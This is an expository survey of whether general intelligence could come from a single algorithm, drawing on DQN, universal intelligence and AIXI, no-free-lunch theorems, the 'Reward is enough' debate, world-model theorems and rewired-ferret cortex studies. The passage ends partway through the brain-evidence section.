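# Artificial General Intelligence as a Single Algorithm: Evidence from Theory, Brains, Cognitive Architectures and Deep Reinforcement Learning

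## What it means for one algorithm to have wide competence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the long-standing goal of building a machine that is competent at many kinds of task, where most AI programs have been competent at one. Some researchers hope that a single algorithm, meaning a finite list of exact instructions that a computer can carry out, could produce skill at almost anything if given the right experience. In the 2015 *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they wanted to build "a single algorithm that would be able to develop a wide range of competencies", which they called a central goal of general artificial intelligence that had eluded earlier efforts. Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score.

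*Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) presents a computer model of how people learn concepts in literature, chess and music. As background, it briefly connects AGI to two older ideas. The first is unified theories of cognition, the AI pioneer Allen Newell's term for theories in which one set of mechanisms explains all of human thought. The second is the hypothesis that the areas of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) that handle sight, hearing, touch and movement all use roughly the same algorithm. Bennett and Gobet define AGI as one algorithm that "has a wide range of competencies" over many different tasks, citing the DQN paper among others.

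Bennett and Gobet do not argue that any of these ideas implies another, and doing so would be hard because the thing that is supposed to be single differs between them. For Newell it is a set of mechanisms. Van der Velde (2023), in *From unified to specific theories of cognition*, describes the unity that cognitive science seemed to have in the 1950s as a single set of mechanisms, "i.e. algorithms", in the plural. In the cortical hypothesis, the single thing is a procedure repeated across the cortex, and in the DQN paper it is a learning procedure. The two definitions of the AI goal also differ slightly, since the 2015 algorithm would *develop* competencies while Bennett and Gobet's algorithm *has* them. When a training procedure develops competence, the system it produces is what has that competence, and the system can be much more or less general than the procedure.

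### Weights, rewards and policies

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel on a screen. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the last layer gives an output, such as a score for every available move. A deep network has many layers. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs improve by some measure. The weights usually start at random values, which make the outputs useless, and by the end of training they hold whatever the network has learned. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the number of layers or the size of each step (the learning rate), and training does not change them.

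DQN learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The textbook account in Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, runs as a loop. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that can be positive or negative. The agent observes the new state, acts again, and so on. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: a deterministic policy gives one action for each state, and a stochastic policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The goal is a policy that brings in the most reward over time. Rewards that come later usually count for less, so the quantity to maximise is

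r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Mnih and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which makes a reward a hundred steps away worth about 37% of an immediate one.

A learning rule states how experience changes what the agent has stored. One of the simplest that Plaat describes is temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward it can expect from state s. When it moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, it corrects the estimate:

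V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose a chess program estimates the value of its position at 0.50, and after the next exchange of moves it reaches a position that it estimates at 0.70, with no reward yet. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first estimate rises to 0.52. Over many games, such corrections carry information about wins and losses back to the estimates for early positions.

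No term in the formula refers to chess. The state could just as well be the view from a car's camera, and the reward a penalty for leaving the lane. This generality is a large part of the single-algorithm claim's appeal. But after a million chess games, the stored values apply only to chess positions. Large problems have too many states to list, so a neural network estimates the values. Plaat points out that such a network has far fewer weights than there are states. Many states therefore share each weight, and correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. This lets the network estimate values for positions it has never seen, but it can also cause forgetting. An agent that reaches a new and different level of a game may forget how to play the earlier one.

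### Three readings of the claim

There are at least three ways in which "one algorithm" could learn to play chess, drive a car and translate French into English.

On the *one learning rule* reading, engineers write a single training procedure and run it three times, each time from fresh random weights, to produce three networks. The chess network cannot drive, and nobody expects it to, because only the procedure is general. DQN fits this reading because Mnih and colleagues trained a different network on each game but kept the architecture, learning algorithm and hyperparameters the same. Plaat notes that a network that had learned one game could not play another well. Two years before the *Nature* paper, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the goal as "a single neural network agent" that would learn as many games as possible.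 A reader could easily take that to mean one network that plays everything, so "algorithm" was a better word for what the team went on to show.

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, Wang (2007) recalls that he and his colleague Ben Goertzel used the term for a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". This definition fits the same reading, since a system that cannot drive today could still meet it, but only if it could learn to drive.

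On the *one trained network* reading, engineers train one network on all three tasks and then freeze it, so the same weights choose the chess move, turn the steering wheel and produce the English sentence. *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, comes close to this reading. It describes competence that transfers across tasks, with knowledge carried from one setting to another "without task-specific retraining". This requires more than having three separate skills, because what the network learned in one task must also help with the next.

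If one algorithm means *one fixed architecture*, the constant part is a set of memories and processes, such as a short-term memory for the current situation, a long-term memory for facts and skills, and a cycle that picks the next action. A cognitive architecture is a theory of such parts implemented on a computer. Chess, driving and translation all use the same parts and differ only in what long-term memory contains, such as openings, traffic rules or French vocabulary. Bennett and Gobet describe the aim as capturing a wide array of intelligent behaviour in a single set of interlinked processes, and they estimate that about 50 architectures are active. The Conversation's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* places Newell's project between two extremes, a brain that is one homogeneous mass of neurons and a brain that is a huge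 collection of task-specific programs. The parts can therefore differ from each other. An architecture may include several learning mechanisms, and a programmer may enter some of its knowledge by hand.

All three readings are alternatives to the approach Wang calls hybrid, in which developers build each function separately, with whatever theory and technique suits it, and then connect the pieces. For example, a company would have a hybrid if it bought a chess engine, a driving system and a translation program and put them behind one menu.

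### What would count as evidence

Any of these readings becomes trivial without a limit on what counts as one algorithm, network or architecture. A program that runs a chess trainer when the task is chess and a driving trainer when the task is driving is technically a single algorithm. Three networks stored in one file, with a switch to select among them, are a single network in the same trivial sense. An ordinary computer is a fixed architecture that can run any program. A useful test has to exclude these cases.

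Testing one learning rule for wide competence means fixing the procedure and hyperparameters, starting from scratch on each task, and including tasks that played no part in choosing the settings. Mnih and colleagues chose their hyperparameters through an informal search on five games, then kept them fixed for the other 44. The variety of tasks matters as much as the number. Atari games share a screen, a joystick and a running score, while chess, driving and translation share very little. Winning or losing provides a reward in chess, but somebody has to decide what makes a translation good and turn that into a number. IEEE reports a related criticism that current systems still depend on people to formulate the problem, choose the architecture and prepare the training data. If people redo that work for every task, the algorithm is only partly responsible for the wide competence.

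The minimum test for one trained network is to freeze its weights and test it on every task. But three separate networks bundled in one file could also pass. To rule that out, the engineers also need to compare the joint network with three separate networks trained on the same data. If learning to translate makes the joint network better at chess than the separate chess network, there is transfer between the skills. If the two play equally well, the joint network may only be storing the skills together. If the joint network plays worse, the skills are interfering with each other.

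A fixed architecture that serves as a theory of the human mind has to meet a different standard. Its memories and processes must stay the same from task to task, and it should match people in how long they take, what mistakes they make and how fast they improve. Playing better chess than any human would count against it. The source of its knowledge also matters, and Bennett and Gobet object on this ground to two earlier models of how people sort things into categories. One, built in the architecture Soar, relied on ready-made dictionaries, which recorded, for example, that a dog has legs and is related to a wolf. The other, built in the architecture CHREST, relied on hand-written chess heuristics, such as attending to pieces under attack. In both cases, they argue, it is unclear whether the performance is due mainly to the model or to the people who prepared its material.

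Success on one reading is therefore weak evidence for success on the others. One learning rule could succeed in three separate training runs even if no single network ever manages two of the tasks. A single network that does all three may have learned them by different rules, for example translation by imitating human examples and driving by reward. An architecture that covers all three tasks may have learned none of them. The readings can hold together, for instance if one procedure, applied once, yields one network that does everything, but each part of that claim would need its own evidence.

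The same gap appears in discussions of the brain. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone, then at an MIT neurobiology group, distinguished a common learning rule from a common computation. Engineers usually train artificial networks with one rule, backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. That rule can produce a huge number of different computations. The cortex could likewise learn the same way everywhere and still process sound and touch differently. Marblestone thought a common learning rule was more plausible for the cortex than a common computation, and a mere common format for communication between areas was more plausible than either.

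The main kinds of evidence line up with the readings roughly as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Reading it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument about universal learners | One learning rule | Whether a real computer could run such a learner |
| Studies of the cortex | One learning rule, in living tissue | What the rest of the brain contributes |
| Cognitive architectures and their fit to human behaviour | One fixed architecture | Where the knowledge comes from |
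| Deep reinforcement learning with separate training for each task | One learning rule | Whether one network could hold several of the skills |
| Experiments with a single network on many tasks | One trained network | Whether the tasks help or hinder each other |
| General-purpose language models in everyday use | One trained network | How much the surrounding tools and people contribute |

### Definitions by performance and by economic value

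Most current definitions of AGI do not specify how many algorithms a system may use. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, groups the definitions by what each one counts as the unit of achievement, such as task performance, the replacement of human labour, a profile of mental abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills. The same system can qualify as AGI under a definition from one group but not under a definition from another.

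*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence tests, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper states that it measures human-level AI, not economic usefulness. OpenAI instead defines AGI by economic usefulness, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *Pathways to AGI*, 2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this wording does not specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most".

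A system made of a hundred unrelated programs could satisfy either definition of AGI if it performed well enough. A single learning rule that reached a modest amateur standard in chess, driving and translation would fall well short of both definitions, but it would be good evidence for the single-algorithm claim. Announcements that AGI has or has not arrived are therefore little evidence about whether one algorithm is enough.

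Of these definitions, the closest to the 2015 aim is the one Aguilera Briones attributes to the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at novel tasks. This definition at least measures learning, and it includes how much experience the learner needs, which the 2015 aim left out. DQN played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional tester it was compared with had practised each one for about two hours.

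## Theoretical arguments for and against a universal learner

The strongest version of the one-learning-rule reading would be a procedure that learns to do well in any environment. Theorists have defined such a procedure exactly, but they have also proved that no computer can run it, and that every procedure a computer can run fails at some task that another procedure masters. The arguments below are about how much these results matter for the tasks people care about.

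### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collect psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boil them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent, or formally its policy, which can take into account everything the agent has observed and done so far.
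- μ is an environment, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The goal is part of μ, because the environment determines what earns reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
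- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify this particular weighting by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In an intelligence test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes a definition based on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

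A toy version with three environments and invented values of K shows how the sum behaves. It compares a chess specialist with a simple learner that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward, given its last two moves.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two levers always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Switching levers each time pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
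| Winning at chess pays | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The specialist scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.0156, or about 0.05. The learner scores 0.225 + 0.075, or 0.30. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, would score below a very basic learning program because it cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It starts by giving every environment in E the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to what happened. If an agent in the toy case pulls the same lever twice and gets a reward both times, the lever-switching environment's weight drops to zero. AIXI then considers every possible future sequence of actions and observations, averages the expected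 rewards using the current weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

This is one learning rule in the fullest sense, since nobody would have to tune it for any task.

No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest one for some environment would require checking all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which. A computer can only find shorter and shorter descriptions, without ever confirming that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that this also makes it hard to build a practical intelligence test from the formula. Even if K were known, the sum over all possible futures would be far too large to compute.

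### A change of language can reverse the ranking

K depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the choice of programming language. Suppose a second language has a built-in instruction for chess but makes levers awkward to describe, so that K is 1 for chess, 4 for the paying lever and 5 for switching. The weights become 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32. The specialist now scores about 0.51 and the learner about 0.08, so their ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

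Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters when measuring the complexity of very long strings, but K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a fixed difference in bits changes a weight by a multiplicative factor. Five bits in the toy case can change a weight by a factor of 32, and a translator of a thousand bits allows a factor of 2^1000. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

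Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. For any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter constructed a reference machine whose prior (the weights an agent starts with) gives this environment most of the weight. An AIXI built on that machine will do nothing for as long as doing nothing has an expected reward above some small threshold ε. It gives a weight of only ε/(1 + ε) to the possibility that the punishment is unreal, so departing can be worth at most that much, which is less than ε. While the agent does nothing, the punishing environment looks exactly like the normal one, so the agent never observes anything that would lower the punishing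 environment's weight.

Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original intelligence measure, and with some reference machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. In a bit-prediction task, a badly chosen machine can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, while random guessing would get half right. An older proof showed that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones.

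Allowing only natural languages would require a satisfactory definition of "natural", which nobody has found. Requiring short translators does not obviously help, because for ε = 0.001 the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. "Short" also has to be measured on some machine, so the original choice of machine remains. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a prior that stops AIXItl, a variant with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

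Pure prediction does not have this problem. AIXI extends a sequence-prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which changing the reference machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. A predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so it can hold a wrong belief about an untried action forever.

More exploration is the natural remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Another method, BayesExp, gets arbitrarily close to the best available reward on average over time, for any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter note that it has to take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of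 average reward by entering a trap it can never leave, because little reward is then available whatever it does. So even with unlimited computing power, it is unclear what the best general learner would be.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are the best-known theorems used as an objection to universal learners. In a simple version, each input in a finite set has a true label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees some of the labels and guesses the rest. If we average over all possible labellings, counting each equally, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right.

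The proof is short for four inputs, which have 16 possible binary labellings. If the learner has seen the first three labels, exactly two labellings agree with them, one with a 0 in fourth place and one with a 1. Any guess is right in one case and wrong in the other, whether it comes from a sophisticated neural network or a coin flip. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the general result that no algorithm beats any other when performance is "averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a particular type". It notes that people often cite this result to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

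The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. The theorem weights all problems equally, which means that the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others, so it assumes that learning is impossible. Equal weighting also means that nearly every problem has no pattern. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), the chance that a random string of bits has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). For a saving of 21 bits, that is less than one in a million. Photographs, sentences and chess games compress by far more than this. The paper also argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure.

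*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption "misguided" for real situations. If simpler problems get more weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, some learners do beat others on average. However, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor* acknowledges that the algorithms with the best guarantees are computable only in the limit. *A Philosophical Treatise* also accepts an old philosophical objection, that it is circular to expect the world to stay orderly mainly because it has been orderly so far.

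This reply does not answer another version of the theorem, which involves no averaging. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) states that every learner has tasks "on which it fails while other learners succeed". For example, given any program that predicts a stream of bits, a second program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The first program is then wrong about every bit in the second program's output. But that stream follows a definite rule, so a learner that happened to have the rule built in would be right every time.

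Solomonoff's method makes only a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can generate. The bit-flipping argument shows that no computable learner can be universal in this strict sense, and Solomonoff's method is universal only because it is not computable.

Mathematics settles little more than this. Any practical algorithm must fail on some problems, but failure on a stream designed to defeat it would matter little to users. Whether one practical algorithm can handle chess, driving, translation and the other tasks people want done depends on what those tasks have in common and how much data and computing they need, and neither the theorem nor the usual reply to it measures these things.

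### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a version of this argument in public in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis pointed out that people evolved to hunt and gather but went on to invent chess, science and modern engineering.

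LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to an account on the trading site Webull. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level" because he considers humans highly specialised. He granted that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation with enough time and memory, but said that it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

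A small calculation shows that LeCun is right about the fraction. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. A yes-or-no classifier assigns an answer to each image, so there are about 2^(10^30) classifiers. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) settings, so it can represent almost none of these classifiers.

But this repeats the no-free-lunch argument, and the same reply works. Almost all of the missing classifiers are patternless lists of yes and no that nobody could use, whereas Hassabis's examples concern breadth across problems that do have structure. Counting functions cannot settle whether human specialisation also rules out many structured and useful tasks. Legg and Hutter considered this question in 2007, writing that much of the brain is devoted to human senses, so a person might not score much higher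 on their measure than some machine-learning algorithms.

The two men disagreed about the concept, but Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January both doubted that large language models would lead to human-level intelligence.

### "Reward is enough"

Legg and Hutter's formula covers all computable environments. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of DeepMind argue that general intelligence needs only one environment, provided that environment is complicated enough. Their argument has roughly five steps.

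1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and a single number, the reward, can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich environment, getting a lot of reward takes many abilities. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember those places and mislead thieves.
3. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities. They serve one goal, so nobody has to set a separate objective for each ability.
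4. The choice of reward may not matter much. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might end up learning about tides, persuading people to help and founding a pebble-collecting company.
5. The most general way to maximise reward is to learn by trial and error. A powerful enough reinforcement learning agent in a rich enough environment could therefore become an artificial general intelligence.

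Step 3 follows almost automatically from step 2, because an agent that succeeds must have the abilities that success requires. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that maximises reward well, perhaps with undiscovered algorithms. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 5, which they present as a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by maximising wins and picked up openings, tactics and endgame play along the way. They concede that such examples are far narrower than the natural world.

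Silver and colleagues also criticise unified cognitive architectures, the tradition of Newell's work and ACT-R, which combine different methods for separate subproblems such as perception and motor control. They argue that these architectures lack a general objective that would explain why each has the parts it has, or what the parts are jointly for. This describes the difference fairly, but the difference is less clearly a defect. A theory of the human mind has to describe the parts that people actually have, which may be there for reasons of evolutionary history. The criticism also applies only to the choice of objective. *Reward is enough* leaves the agent's internal structure open and allows that the agent might divide its work into predicting, modelling and planning. An agent that maximises one reward could therefore turn out to have a fixed architecture with many different parts.

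### Can one number express every goal?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept much of this argument but propose replacing the single reward number with a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective, such as food, safety and company. They agree that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language use, but doubt that it could account for social intelligence, the full range of human language or rapid adaptation to new goals. Tracking objectives separately lets an agent switch priorities almost at once, because it keeps information that is lost when the rewards are combined into one total.

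Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies. The fast one scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, the cautious one scores 0 and 1, and the balanced one scores 0.4 on both. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced policy always totals 0.4, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more. No choice of weights will make the robot pick the balanced policy, even if its owner prefers it.

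Their other example is a strict priority, in which any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. If safety varies continuously, no single score can reproduce this ordering. Each level of safety would need its own separate interval of scores to cover the different speeds, and the number line cannot fit that many separate intervals.

The robot example rules out weighted sums, but not all single-number rewards. The owner could reward the robot at the end of the day with the lower of its two totals. The balanced policy would then earn 0.4 and the others nothing. However, this reward depends on the whole day, while most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action taken and the situation that follows.

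*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks Markov rewards can express. It considers three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events that policies produce. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but the paper proves that each type also includes tasks they cannot express.

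One of their small examples has two situations and two actions, like a guard who passes two doors and may leave either one unlocked, but not both. If all three acceptable policies must be equally good, then leaving the first door unlocked must earn as much reward as locking it, and the same is true of the second. Leaving both unlocked then earns just as much, so the reward doesn't rule it out. If the acceptable policies only have to be better than the forbidden one, a small penalty for each unlocked door is enough.

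Later work reached similar conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what an agent could do as well as what it does. An instruction to always be able to go back is an example of the last kind. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a vector reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. This result supports Vamplew and colleagues' preference for vector rewards.

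These results weaken *Reward is enough* less than their titles suggest. Silver and colleagues let the reward depend on the whole history, so the Markov results do not apply to them directly. Abel and colleagues, however, doubt that such rewards are practical to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Silver and colleagues also separate their hypothesis from the claim that rewards can express all goals. They need only some reward whose pursuit requires many abilities, such as the pebble reward, which can be expressed. The results still matter to anyone who wants to give a general agent a particular goal. Vamplew and colleagues think that even if a single reward did produce general intelligence, the risk of harmful behaviour would make this a bad way to build it.

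None of this is an argument against a single algorithm, since a learner with a vector reward can still be one algorithm. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence, arguing that it does not explain what we observe.

### What a general agent must know

*Reward is enough* leaves open what a successful agent would have inside it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question with a proof that applies to any agent, however it was built or trained. It challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Much of reinforcement learning, including the Atari program DQN, is "model-free" in this spirit, in that the agent learns what to do without being trained to predict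 what will happen.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and rules that do not change. The agent can see which state it is in, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it with probability at least 0.72. This limit must hold for every such goal, although the proof uses only a small subset of them.

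Under these conditions, anyone who can watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n is 11, 0.075 when n is 101, and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must encode more accurate knowledge in their policies. Very rare events are an exception, since an imperfect agent can succeed without knowing much about them.

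The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. With its first action, the agent must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most 50 times in 100 presses or that it opens more than 50 times. A competent agent picks the likelier one. The agent then faces the same choice with 60, 70 and 80 in place of 50. If its choice changes at around 70, we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time, even though the agent never stated a probability.

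Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the very next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely each outcome is, so its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. In an experiment, the team trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the team could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

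The theorem implies little about how an agent is organised. It shows that the information is present in the policy, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show the agent using that information to plan. The model also need not be a separate part of the agent. This is a weaker sense of "world model" than some researchers intend, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as surprisingly ambiguous. So the result does not favour a cognitive architecture with separate modules over one large network. It does weaken one reason for model-free training, which was to avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. Every general agent has to learn this somehow, and agents such as DeepMind's Dreamer do so by learning an explicit world model.

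Generality here also means handling many goals in one environment, whereas chess, driving and translation are better described as different environments. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning one that includes what causes what. They show that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, which no driver does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents with only a partial view.

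The theorem assumes a competent agent and derives what it must know, but does not provide a way to produce one. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and possibly much harder. Learning such a model is easy for a random environment with 20 states, but only experiments can show whether a given learning rule can do it for a city street with a practical amount of data.

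## Evidence from the brain: does the cortex run one learning algorithm?

People learn to cope with city streets from a practical amount of experience, so at least one general learner of this kind exists. If the brain learned sight, hearing, touch and movement in the same way, it would be an example of one learning rule producing wide competence. Most of the evidence concerns the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex.

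### Mountcastle's hypothesis

In the 1950s the American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that the cortex is organised in columns, stacks of neurons that run through its depth and respond to similar stimuli. In 1978 he proposed that small circuits of this kind do much the same processing in every region. As quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, he saw "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, a region is visual because its connections bring it signals from the eyes. *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) points out that this would greatly simplify brain research, since any finding about one module would apply to the whole cortex.

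In a 1988 restatement, Mountcastle wrote that the repeated circuits differ in wiring and processing from one major brain structure to another.

The wording changed as the idea spread to AI. Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to brain theory, wrote in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that all cortical regions perform "a common algorithm". The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle had claimed only a similar processing function. *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) reports that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng credited Hawkins with popularising the idea that much of intelligence might come from "one learning algorithm". Mountcastle's version is closer to what Marblestone called a common computation, while Ng's is a common learning rule.

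In a *Wired* article quoted in The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013), Ng recalled that early AI researchers mostly followed Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as thousands of simple agents, which meant building separate modules for language, speech and so on. The single-algorithm hypothesis made the job look much smaller. According to the forum post *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, it drew Ng as a young researcher towards work that might lead to general AI, although he still thought AGI was far off.

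Anatomy could not settle whether the cortex runs one learning algorithm. In 1988, Cynader reported that participants in a conference discussion had not agreed on how large the cortical module was or what it consisted of. Besides, tissue that looks the same in two places may still do different things. A more direct test is to send a piece of cortex a kind of signal it does not normally receive and see what develops.

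### Rewired ferrets

In a normal ferret, signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex (V1) through a relay in the thalamus, and signals from the ear reach the primary auditory cortex (A1) through a neighbouring relay. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They destroyed a midbrain structure where fibres from the eye normally end, and cut off the auditory relay from its usual input. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay, which passed visual signals to A1 along its ordinary connections. The researchers examined the animals as adults.

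Neurons in V1 respond best to edges at a particular tilt, and neurons that prefer the same tilt sit together in patches, which form an orientation map. At pinwheel centres, patches for all the tilts meet like slices of a pie. Roe and colleagues had reported in 1990 and 1992 that rewired A1 had a map of visual space and individual neurons that preferred particular tilts. Sharma and colleagues showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and found that the tilt-preferring neurons in their A1 also formed an orientation map. A1 in two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

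| Measurement | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of tuning to tilt | High | Equally high | No visual response |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
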